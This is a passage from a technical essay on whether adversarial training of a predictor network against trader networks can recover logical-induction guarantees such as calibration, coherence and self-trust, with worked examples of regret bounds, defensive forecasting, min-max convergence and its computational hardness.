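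But violations between a claim and its negation rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, which is roughly the score when a claim and its negation are priced at 0.50 and 0.74. Comparing these two prices is one of the simplest checks, and even the smallest trader class would cover it. The small share of yes-or-no questions in the training data may partly explain the rise. The result only partly supports the sceptic, since accuracy training made most related answers more consistent but left errors that a very simple trader could exploit, and in one case made them larger.

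Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tend to have better Brier scores. They also tried adjusting forecasts already made by trading related answers against each other. This improved results on the consistency checks they targeted, but not on the other checks or the Brier score.

Training for both accuracy and consistency has worked better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that searched for news and answered each question separately. For every question, another model wrote related ones, such as its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of claims, each implying the next. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revised the forecasts. Its loss combined the Brier score, penalties for inconsistency and a penalty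 for moving far from the original forecasts. The table shows the changes from the original forecasts; negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Chains of implied claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with consistency penalties | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
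| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The forecasts in the last row were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on working out why two forecasts disagree, which a model doesn't learn from a penalty on the numbers alone.

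*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a language model for describing its own behaviour correctly. In one experiment, the model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, but for half of them it never saw the bias stated. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips of 40 of those coins. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the model's stated biases and the biases of its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

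In a second experiment, the model wrote rules for which requests it would refuse. Training the rules to fit its behaviour raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the rules cut failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. These results show that a plain reward can make answers from separate contexts agree, and that the agreement can extend to new cases, though they don't concern the prices of logical claims.

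All these methods use comparisons that somebody has set up. Pres, Ruis and colleagues paired each behaviour with a question about it, and Yuan and colleagues had a model write questions with specified relationships. Yuan and colleagues suggest training another model to identify which events are related and how. A learned trader could do this if it found profitable links that nobody had listed.

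## Which guarantees survive when the traders are a limited class of networks?

The logical induction criterion protects a predictor from every efficient trader, whereas a training game can at best protect it from the traders that one kind of network can represent. Part of the theory still applies to this limited class. If the class is finite, a designer can calculate an upper bound on every trader's gains after a given number of rounds.

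### A limit on the gains of a million traders

Suppose N traders bet on one claim per round, and each claim's truth becomes known before the next round. Each trader buys between −1 and 1 shares. Its order can depend on anything it has seen so far but must vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys f shares at price p gains g = f × (w − p), where w is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false, so g is between −1 and 1.

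The predictor uses the multiplicative-weights method, a standard way to combine experts. It keeps a weight for each trader, which serves as the trader's wealth. Every weight starts at 1, and after each round the predictor multiplies it by e^(ηg), where g is the trader's gain in that round and η is a small fixed number, so traders that have done well become more influential. The predictor sets each price so that the weighted sum of the traders' orders can't gain, whether the claim is true or false.

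To find the limit, note that the curve e^(ηg) bends upwards. Between g = −1 and g = 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its end points:

e^(ηg) ≤ ½(e^η + e^(−η)) + g × ½(e^η − e^(−η)).

Because of how the predictor set the price, the weighted average of g is at most zero. The total weight therefore grows in each round by a factor of at most ½(e^η + e^(−η)), which is never more than e^(η²/2). After T rounds the total is at most N × e^(Tη²/2). A trader that has gained G has a weight of e^(ηG), and this can't exceed the total, so

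G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(2 ln N / T), where it equals √(2T ln N). Dividing by T gives

average gain per round ≤ √(2 ln N / T).

With N = 1,000,000 and T = 100,000, ln N is about 13.8 and the limit is about 0.017 dollars per round, or 1,660 dollars in total. A trillion traders would raise the per-round limit only to 0.024 dollars. The proof requires no assumptions about the outcomes, so the limit holds even if an adversary decides each outcome after seeing the price.

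Neural networks with weights of limited precision also form a finite class. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each is one of 2^16,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 11,090. The limit would fall to 0.01 after about 220 million rounds, a feasible number, but no computer could keep a separate weight for each of the 2^16,000 networks, as the method requires. A training game keeps one trader or a few instead, and the limit doesn't establish whether gradient training then reaches equally safe prices.

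### Defensive forecasting

The proof needs a price at which the combined order can't gain. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proves that such a price always exists for a yes-or-no claim. Defensive forecasting means choosing predictions so that a given betting strategy can't profit from them. As in the proof for MarketMaker, the traders' orders cancel at that price unless it is 0 or 1.

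In their survey of the method, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) find the price by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten halvings locate it to within about 0.001, so a million traders need about ten million order calculations per round. This takes far less computation than MarketMaker's search through every list of fractions, but halving works for only one claim at a time. For linked claims, *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a lemma by Takemura that extends the result to much more general sets of outcomes, including any finite list of admissible worlds. The lemma proves that suitable predictions exist, but finding them can still be hard.

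Perdomo and Recht also cover infinitely many traders. The designer picks a fixed list of features, numbers calculated from the claim and its price, and each trader's order is a weighted sum of them. For each feature, the predictor keeps a running total of the feature times the pricing error w − p. It then picks a price at which the next error can't push these totals further in their current direction. If the squares of the features never add up to more than 1, and neither do the squares of a trader's weights, no trader's average profit per round exceeds 1/√T after T rounds, or about 0.003 after 100,000 rounds. This guarantee covers a trader network whose last layer can change while its earlier layers stay fixed, but not one that learns new features.

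A predictor can be safe from a very weak class of traders and still predict badly. Suppose the class has only two traders, one that always buys a share and one that always sells one. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting then produces a predictor that repeats the last outcome. If the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, its prices run 0, 1, 0, 1. Every price is as wrong as possible, yet neither trader is ever more than a dollar ahead. A third trader that orders 1 − 2p shares, where p is the price, would gain a dollar every round, so adding it to the class would force the predictor to do better.

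Vovk and colleagues tested a richer class, in which each trader bets only when the price is near one particular value. They gave the predictor 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again during the ones after stalling around 0.5 for a while.

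### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Two other research fields study the same kind of safety. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to stop prediction programs from treating groups of people unfairly. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) calls a predictor multiaccurate if the average of f × (w − p) is zero for every function f in some class, where f depends only on the case. The predictor is multicalibrated if this also holds separately among the cases that share a price. A multiaccurate predictor is therefore safe from traders that place orders without seeing prices, and a multicalibrated one is also safe from traders that see them.

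For example, suppose 70% of the claims in some group are true, and the predictor prices half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.5, regardless of which are true. A trader that places the same order on the whole group breaks even, because the average price is 0.7. A trader that sells at 0.9 and buys at 0.5 gains an average of 0.2 per share.

Outcome indistinguishability comes from cryptography. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a tester that receives a case with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one or the result of a coin flip that comes up 1 with the predictor's stated probability. The predictor passes if no tester in the class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than invented ones. Write A(1) and A(0) for the tester's answers, 1 to accept and 0 to reject, when the outcome is 1 or 0. The difference between its two acceptance rates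 is then the average of

(A(1) − A(0)) × (w − p),

which is exactly the average profit of a trader that orders A(1) − A(0) shares.

A predictor can pass this test without being close to the truth. If half of the claims are true and no tester in the class can tell which, a predictor that prices every claim at 0.5 passes. Dwork and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a model can be wrong in a way that no efficient inspection would detect. The test should allow such uninformative prices for remote digits of pi, since a predictor that can't compute them should be unsure.

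### Each property needs its own trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any predictor lacking that property. The same proof works for a smaller class of traders only if the class includes that trader.

Calibration needs some of the simplest traders, each of which always bets in one direction when the price is near a given value. Twenty price bands and two directions make 40 traders, so after 100,000 rounds none of them can have gained more than about 860 dollars. If a band contains a tenth of the claims, its average price is therefore within 0.086 of the proportion of its claims that are true. The guarantee is weaker for bands that contain fewer claims.

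Coherence requires traders that compare the prices of related claims. A logical inductor learns every linear relationship between claims that an efficient program can list. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, and the inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about 3 before it can identify the true claims. A trader network enforces such a relationship only if it can recognise the relationship from the text of the claims.

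A predictor learns to assign high probabilities to theorems before they are proved because traders buy theorems priced below 1 and wait for the proofs. The logical induction criterion guarantees this for every efficiently generated list of theorems, because each list has a trader that buys its theorems. A network can play this role only for lists it can recognise. If bets close at the end of each batch, the network also profits only from theorems that already have proofs, and the predictor has to generalize from those to unproved ones.

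Non-dogmatism means that the price of an undecidable claim never tends to 0 or 1. The trader that enforces this at the lower end keeps buying the claim as its price falls towards 0. It gains only in admissible worlds where the claim is true, and no proof ever confirms those gains. If a game rewards only guaranteed profit or settled bets, this trader earns nothing, however large its network. A designer who wants this property has to impose it directly, for instance by keeping the price of every unproved claim between 0.001 and 0.999.

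Self-trust needs claims about the predictor's own later prices. Let H be the claim that tomorrow's price of A will be above 0.70, and suppose that today H costs 0.50 and "A and H" costs 0.30. The predictor is then giving A a probability of only 0.60 if its own price for A tomorrow is above 0.70. A trader buys one share of "A and H" for 0.30 and sells 0.7 shares of H for 0.35, which leaves it 5 cents. If H turns out false, both claims pay nothing and the trader keeps the 5 cents. If tomorrow's price is 0.72, H is true, so the trader pays out 0.70 on H and sells a share of A for 0.72. Its share of "A and H" now pays exactly when A is true, which covers the share of A it sold, so the trader keeps 7 cents whether or not A is true.

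| Property | Trader that profits if it fails | What the trader needs | In a game with separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | bets one way when the price is near a given value | prices and settled claims | survives on settled claims |
| Coherence | buys and sells linked claims | all the linked prices at once | survives for links the network recognises |
| Learning ahead of proof | buys theorems priced below 1 and waits | a way to recognise the list, and time | survives only by generalizing from settled claims |
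| Non-dogmatism | buys an undecided claim at ever lower prices | credit for gains that nothing guarantees | lost |
| Self-trust | trades against the predictor's later price | claims about later prices, and lasting holdings | lost |

### A ladder of coherence

How much coherence survives depends on how many claims a trader can combine. Dragonevskiy considers traders whose portfolios contain at most k related claims. The guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, so a predictor is safe from these traders exactly when its prices on each group of at most k related claims, taken separately, are coherent. Dragonevskiy calls this local coherence, and each increase in k brings it closer to full coherence.

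The ten claims "this remote digit of pi is a 0", "it is a 1" and so on show how much the steps can differ. Suppose the predictor gives all ten the same price. If a trader can combine only two claims, a price of 0.50 is safe, because two mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 0.50. At that price, a trader that can combine all ten can sell a tenth of a share in each, receiving 0.50 and paying out 0.10, because exactly one claim is true. The table gives the highest safe common price at several steps, with the total Brier loss over the ten claims.

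| Claims per portfolio | Highest safe price | Guaranteed profit for a ten-claim trader | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Dragonevskiy showed that moving prices to the nearest consistent ones never raises their total Brier loss. This also holds at every step of the ladder, so partial coherence is still useful.

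For a fixed k, the time needed to check local coherence grows only as a power of the number of claims, but the power rises with k. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten. Checking full coherence is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One is deciding whether a long statement that joins claims with "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A price of 1 for such a statement is coherent only if the statement can be true.

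Dragonevskiy predicts that a model trained against portfolios of up to k claims will become coherent on new examples of those patterns, but not on patterns that need k + 1 claims. This prediction goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that safety against portfolios of up to k claims doesn't guarantee coherence on patterns that need k + 1. Training might still produce that coherence.

### How much larger than its traders must a predictor be?

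When a trader limited to one share gains more than ε per claim on average, moving the prices by ε times its orders lowers the average Brier loss by more than ε². The initial loss is at most 1, so a designer needs fewer than 1/ε² such corrections (10,000 for ε = 0.01), and the finished predictor need not contain more traders than that.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a theorem of this form in 2009. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that their notion of indistinguishability is the same as multiaccuracy. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the largest tester has size s, a predictor of size about s/ε² is also enough when the testers see its predictions.

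The predictor's size can grow steeply if traders can look up the prices of other claims, as they can under the logical induction criterion, because each correction may then contain several copies of the previous predictor. If every trader looks up two prices and the predictor needs 100 corrections, its size could grow by a factor of 2^100. Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Suppose claims come in levels of increasing difficulty, and a few answers on one level are enough to work out an answer on the next. A small trader can look up the predictor's prices on level 6, combine them, and bet on a claim on level 7. To be safe from such traders, the predictor has to be right on every level, even though no trader could solve the top level by itself. Logical claims often depend on each other in this way. A game with small batches limits the problem, because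 its trader sees only the prices in the batch.

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that a predictor can be safe from traders much larger than itself if the designer chooses its size after the source of claims is fixed. If the size is fixed first, the truth of the claims may take slightly more computation than the predictor can do, and a slightly larger trader can work out the answers and bet on them. To choose the size, the designer starts with a small predictor and looks for a trader that can gain more than ε, allowing traders as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size. If there is one, the designer builds it into the predictor and searches again with a higher size limit. Each step lowers the squared error by at least ε², so the process has to stop, and then no trader within the size limit can gain more than ε. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*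 (2025), which replaced *Supersimulators*, uses the result to study which properties of a function a small sample can reveal.

The guaranteed sizes are far too large to be practical. If the limit on gains is 0.1 and a claim is n bits long, the size might have to reach n to the power 10^300. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the process stops early for a particular source of claims. Remote digits of pi may be such a source, since traders too small to predict them can't exploit a price of 0.1.

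### Larger classes and longer runs

A network of fixed size does the same amount of computation on day 10 as on day 10 million, whereas a polynomial-time trader can take n³ steps on day n. Restricting traders to fixed networks therefore weakens the guarantees, which is partly welcome. A logical inductor has to price the nth binary digit of pi almost correctly by day n, while a predictor that only has to be safe from fixed networks can stay at 0.5 once those networks can't compute the digits. But the restriction also removes useful guarantees about how quickly the predictor learns. For example, fixed networks don't guarantee that the price on day n for theorem number n² of an efficiently generated list approaches 1. A logical inductor does guarantee this, because a program that skips ahead through the list still runs in polynomial time.

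A designer can let the class of traders grow, for example by including, after T rounds, every network that √T bits can describe. The limit on average gains is then about 0.037 after a million rounds, when the class includes networks of up to 1,000 bits, and 0.004 after ten billion, when it includes networks of up to 100,000 bits. Restarting the weights each time the number of rounds doubles makes these limits at most about 2.4 times larger. Every network eventually joins the class, and its average gain still tends to zero.

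This growth doesn't cover a program that needs a bigger network every day, unless the designer counts the program as one trader. The limit depends on the number of strategies, not on how long each one runs, so a short program adds few rounds. The predictor still has to run the program, which takes more computation the longer the program runs.

A limit on average gains is also weaker than the logical induction criterion, which limits total gains. In the first example, the limit on average gains allows a total of √(2T ln N), which is 1,660 dollars after 100,000 rounds and 16,600 after 10 million. For a finite class, total gains can be limited by giving each trader an allowance of 1 dollar and enforcing it as Budgeter does. If the combined order never gains, the traders' total wealth never exceeds N dollars, so no trader can ever gain more than N − 1. With a million traders, each can gain at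 most 999,999 dollars over an infinite run, so no trader that can keep its losses within 1 dollar exploits the prices. Within 100,000 rounds this bound is uninformative, because a trader limited to one share per round couldn't gain that much anyway.

### Frozen weights

The largest gap between the criterion and ordinary training is that the criterion applies to a learning process that never ends, while developers usually stop training and release a network with fixed weights.

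The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a single day's prices, because a sequence can satisfy it despite any finite stretch of bad prices. If someone set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, but a network copied from that day would be useless.

A predictor that posts the same prices forever also fails the criterion if it misprices even one provable claim. If it prices a theorem at 0.99, a trader can wait for the proof to appear, then buy one share every day and gain a cent each time, without limit. To meet the criterion, the predictor would have to give exactly 1 to every provable claim and less than 1 to every other. If it could price claims of any length, we could use it to decide whether any given claim is provable, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. So no such predictor meets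 the criterion, regardless of how it is trained.

A weaker guarantee survives freezing if new claims come from the same source as the training claims and each trader applies one fixed rule to all of them. The designer saves a copy of the predictor in every round and picks one copy at random for each new claim. The expected gain of any trader chosen in advance is then at most the average limit from training, which was 0.017 for a million traders and 100,000 rounds. For the trader that turns out best, the limit rises to about 0.036 after allowing for luck at 99% confidence.

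The drawback of this conversion, according to Gibbs and Tibshirani, is that it yields a complicated predictor with random outputs. Averaging the saved versions' prices would be simpler, but it doesn't preserve the limit on average gains when a trader's order depends on the price it sees. They also prove that a predictor trained on n examples to be both calibrated and multiaccurate has, in the worst case, an error of at least a constant times n^(−2/5). Halving this error takes at least 5.7 times as much data, while halving the limit on average gains takes 4 times as much.

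The guarantee for saved versions fails as soon as users ask about different kinds of claims. Training could continue after release, but an opponent could then plan around the way the predictor learns. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a small game in which such an opponent earns about 1/2 per round against a learner with low regret, compared with only 1/3 from committing to one fixed strategy. Opponents can't exploit players that respond to calibrated forecasts in this way, although games with budgets need a more elaborate kind of calibration.

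A network's prices can still change after its weights are frozen. The 2016 algorithm is also a fixed program, and its prices improve because each day it receives more proofs and computes for longer. A network could work similarly if it took recent proofs and its own past errors as input. Its weights would then store a method of learning as well as a set of estimates. A designer would have to train it on long sequences of claims whose proofs arrive late, and a network that can take in only a limited amount of text would eventually have to drop part of its record of proofs and errors.

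## Does the training game converge?

The multiplicative-weights method calculates each price so that the traders' combined order can't gain. A training game instead adjusts the predictor's weights in response to the trader's current orders, while the trader's weights are also changing. Even with one price and one order, these adjustments may never settle on the right price.

### A game with two numbers

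Suppose half of the claims of some type are true, and the predictor prices them all at 1/2 + u. The trader buys s shares of each, with negative numbers for sales. Its average profit per claim is

s × (1/2 − (1/2 + u)) = −su.

The solution is u = 0 and s = 0. At a price of 0.50, no order makes money on average, and if the trader orders nothing, the predictor gains nothing by changing its price.

A gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.1s to u, because the predictor raises the price of whatever the trader buys. It subtracts 0.1u from s, because the trader sells when the price is too high. If both players step at the same time, then

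(u + 0.1s)² + (s − 0.1u)² = 1.01 × (u² + s²).

The distance from the solution, √(u² + s²), grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. Over 1,000 steps, it grows by a factor of about 145.

Suppose the game starts at a price of 0.60 with no orders. The trader begins to sell, so the price falls. After 16 steps the price has fallen to about 0.50, but the trader is selling 0.11 shares of each claim, its largest order so far. The price therefore keeps falling. By step 32 the trader has stopped selling, but the price is about 0.38, which is further from 0.50 than at the start. A full cycle takes 63 steps.

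These figures ignore the limits on prices and stakes. If prices must stay between 0 and 1, the circle grows until, after about 350 steps, the price swings from 0 to 1 and back. A designer who stopped the run at a random moment could get almost any price for a claim that is true half the time.

Taking turns helps a little. If the trader updates only after the predictor does, using the new price, the distance stays roughly constant and the price oscillates between 0.40 and 0.60 forever.

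### What a cost on the stake changes

If the trader is charged s²/2 for its order, its profit becomes −su − s²/2. The predictor's step is unchanged, but the trader's step now also shrinks its order by a tenth. Each step multiplies the distance by about √0.91, a decrease of about 4.6%. Starting from 0.60, the price is within 0.001 of 0.50 after 100 steps.

An anchor on the predictor also has a damping effect. Half the Brier loss on these claims adds u²/2, apart from a constant, to the predictor's loss, which pulls the price directly towards 0.50. This works only for claims with known answers, so on open claims the damping has to come from the penalty on the trader.

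Capping stakes does not damp the circling. With a cap of one share, the best order jumps from selling a share to buying one as the price falls below 0.50, and a trader that learns in small steps always lags behind the jump.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves these results for the same game under different names. In its example of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator outputs a single number, the real data all equal 0, and the detector, which tries to tell fake data from real, is a straight line through 0. If both networks update simultaneously, they move away from the solution at any step size. If the detector's slope is capped and it takes a fixed number of steps per round, training generally fails to converge. With a squared penalty on the slope instead, training converges if it starts near the solution and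 the steps are small enough.

They also tested the penalty on full-sized image generators. Without it, the generators soon produced little variety, but adding it made training stable, even for faces at 1024 × 1024. Their general proof covers only runs that start close to a solution. A method that circles in a small game can still work in a large one, since one of the methods that failed on their two-number example had already worked well on images.

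The cost weakens the pressure on the predictor to correct small pricing errors. At an error of 0.01, the best trader orders only 0.01 shares, compared with a whole share under a cap. The pressure is therefore a hundred times weaker, and other parts of the predictor's loss can easily outweigh it.

### What networks add

The two-number game has a solution because it meets the conditions of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies when the score is convex (straight or curving upwards) in the minimizing player's choices and concave (straight or curving downwards) in the maximizing player's. If the choices are also suitably limited, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. When the players choose the weights of two neural networks, the score normally curves both upwards and downwards in each player's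 weights, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Training can therefore stop at a price that a trader could still exploit. Suppose 80% of the claims of some type are true, but the price is 0.50. The trader has a single weight a and buys a − p shares at price p, or none if a is below p. If a is 0.3, the trader buys nothing, and a small change in a makes no difference, so its gradient is zero. The predictor's gradient is also zero. Both players are at a stationary point, where no small change helps either of them, yet a trader with a = 0.8 would buy 0.3 shares and gain an average of 0.09 per claim.

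The training game may also have no equilibrium. Suppose 60% of one type of claim and 40% of another are true, but the predictor is too simple to tell them apart and gives both the same price. The trader's network has room for only one strategy, either buying the first type or selling the second. If it buys the first type, training raises the price to 0.60, where buying is no longer profitable. But selling the second type now earns 0.20 a share, so the trader learns to do that, and the price falls to 0.40. Buying the first type then earns 0.20 again, so the cycle repeats, and no combination of price and strategy is stable.

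A larger predictor could price the two types separately, but large networks also share weights between tasks. Suppose a predictor learns to price negations consistently, then trains for a long time against a trader that only compares paraphrases. Nothing in the later training keeps the negation prices consistent. If the trader has forgotten how to exploit negations, its profit can be close to zero even though the predictor's old error has returned.

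Since 2018, researchers have proved convergence for some games between networks. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies networks with a single layer of units between input and output. It proves that alternating steps converge to an equilibrium exponentially fast, with high probability, if the layer is wide enough and the starting weights are random and suitably small. The score must be convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, even though it is neither in the weights. Each network also needs a curved penalty on its outputs. A training game could provide these penalties with an anchor on the prices and a squared penalty on the orders.

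The theorem requires very wide networks, and the required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. For 1,000 claims described by 100 numbers each, it is on the order of ten million units, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that each network reads fixed data, but the trader has to read the predictor's prices, which change at every step. So the proof doesn't cover this game, though it does show that training doesn't inevitably circle when the players are networks.

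### How hard it is to find a stationary point

For a single network with a smooth loss, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in fairly few steps. The number of steps grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 steps. Until recently, nobody knew whether anything similar holds for two players.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gave a first answer by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard if one player's choice can limit the other's. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path with one end must have another, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including finding equilibria in ordinary two-player games.

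A training game doesn't have joint limits of that kind, because the trader's cap doesn't depend on the prices. But Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has separate limits. They relate this hardness to circling. Gradient descent on one loss reduces that loss as it goes, but when one player descends and the other ascends, there is in general no quantity that improves in this way.

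More results followed within months:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, showed that a method that learns about the game only by evaluating the score and its gradient can need a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables. This holds even if PPAD problems turn out to be easy.
- *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), by the same four researchers, proved PPAD-hardness for scores that contain only products of two variables and simpler terms, with each variable in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved hardness for quadratic scores.
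- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that very high precision is hard even with one number per player. Making the allowed error a million times smaller can require about a thousand times as many evaluations from any method that doesn't use randomness.

These theorems rule out a gradient method that quickly reaches a stationary point in every smooth game. But they concern the worst case, and a game about prices may not resemble the games in the PPAD proofs, which encode logic circuits. The precision required in the theorems also becomes stricter as the number of variables grows. For games between two teams, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether reaching a fixed precision is also hard.

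A stationary point is also the wrong target for a designer who wants unexploitable prices. The trader with a = 0.3 had reached one while the price was wrong by 0.30, and the multiplicative-weights method limits the average gains of a million traders without finding a stationary point of any network. So the hardness results explain why training may not converge, but they don't show that unexploitable prices are unattainable.

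An older result is more closely related to the prices. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) proves that no deterministic forecaster can achieve weak calibration in time polynomial in both the number of outcomes and the precision, unless randomized programs can solve every PPAD problem quickly. Weak calibration is a smoothed form of calibration in which a forecast of 0.74 counts partly towards the group at 0.7 and partly towards the group at 0.8.

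The proof uses the forecaster to solve two-player games. In each round, the forecaster predicts both players' moves, and each player makes nearly the best reply to the move predicted for the other. If the forecasts match what the players then do, each player is making nearly the best reply to the other's actual play, so their play is an approximate equilibrium.

The theorem suggests that pricing large batches of linked claims could be hard, because each admissible world is a separate outcome and the number of worlds can double with every added claim. For a single yes-or-no claim, repeatedly halving an interval still finds a suitable price quickly.

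### Better steps and averages

An extragradient step is a remedy for circling. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the new point, and then apply those gradients from the point where they started. Each player therefore responds to where the other is heading. An optimistic step has nearly the same effect. It doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which requires storing one extra gradient. The table shows both methods on the two-number game, starting from a price of 0.60 with no orders and ignoring the limits on prices and stakes.

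| Steps of size 0.1 | Distance from the solution after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Gradient computations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | 0.16 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Alternating | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.06 | 0.0007 | 2 |
| Both at once, with a cost of half s² | 0.0008 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |

Either kind of step takes little enough compute to try. But as Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out, the guarantees for optimistic methods no longer hold once neural networks choose the moves. The steps also don't help a trader that is stuck or has forgotten a strategy. There appears to be no published test of them on a game between a predictor and a trader.

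Averaging the price over training compensates for the circling when the steps alternate. After 1,000 alternating steps, the average price in the two-number game is within about 0.002 of 0.50, although the price itself is still moving between 0.40 and 0.60. Averaging fails with simultaneous steps because the later, wider laps dominate the average.

For networks, averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the prices, so it is again safer to pick a saved copy at random for each claim, though this requires storing the copies and makes the answers random. Gibbs and Tibshirani avoid both the game and the randomness in a related problem, where one predictor has to serve users with many different loss functions. Their direct method has the same error rate, up to logarithmic factors, as methods based on a two-player game. The two approaches did about equally well in tests on simulated and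 sales data.

### Exact best responses

Another remedy is to let the trader find its best response before each predictor step. In the two-number game with a cost of half s², the best order is −u, and the pricing error shrinks by a tenth at each step. If a cap of one share replaces the cost, a step of 0.1 moves the price from 0.56 to 0.46, and the next step moves it back. The price stays within one step of the right answer, and smaller steps bring it closer.

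Exact responses also avoid the worst of the hardness results. If the trader chooses its portfolio directly, without a network, its guaranteed profit is concave in that portfolio, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. For games that are concave on one side, the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a local solution grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the precision. The trader won't get stuck, but the predictor can still stop at a local solution where the trader makes money.

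The amount of compute needed depends on how the trader finds its response. Linear programs and formulas work only for claims whose links are already known, while a trader network has to learn its response. If the network needs 1,000 training steps for each predictor step, a run of 10,000 predictor steps requires ten million trader steps, and the quality of the response is still limited by the training.

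Exact best responses have been tested more directly than the other remedies here. Dragonevskiy trained language models against exact formulas for pairs of claims, and half of the runs without an anchor collapsed into uninformative prices. In later runs, Dragonevskiy added an anchor, tested the current version on held-out claims every 200 steps, and kept the best version at the end. Selecting a version this way is a sensible precaution if training may circle or collapse, but it means that good final results don't show that the game converged.

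### Keeping past traders

A predictor can't safely reopen an old exploit if the trader that used it is still in the game. In the example with two types of claim, a predictor that faces both the buyer and the seller does best at a price of 0.50, where each trader earns 0.10 a share. When the predictor faced only one of them at a time, the other could always earn 0.20 a share. Only a predictor that can distinguish the two types can bring both profits to zero.

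The double oracle algorithm makes this systematic. It keeps a list of strategies for each player, solves the small game restricted to those lists, and computes each player's best response to the solution. It adds these responses to the lists and repeats until neither response is an improvement. In a game with finitely many strategies, it always ends at an equilibrium, though it may have to list nearly all of them first. Listing that many is infeasible for networks with 2^16,000 possible settings, so the policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method replaces the exact best responses with trained networks and stops after a few rounds.

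In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of PSRO to protect a learning rule from exploitation in repeated matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In each of six training rounds, the researchers froze the rule, trained a new opponent to exploit it, and then trained the rule for 200 more steps against a mixture that included the exploiters found so far. An exploiter's gain fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round of play, where a win is worth 1.

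That cuts the gain by more than half, but what remains is far from zero. Matching pennies also has only two moves, while a trader can combine orders on thousands of claims. In a training game, each round would require a full training run for a new trader, and the predictor would have to evaluate every trader it keeps in its later steps. The experiment supports keeping old traders to guard against forgetting, but it gives little reason to expect that six or even sixty of them would cover the strategies a new trader could find.

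### Randomised prices

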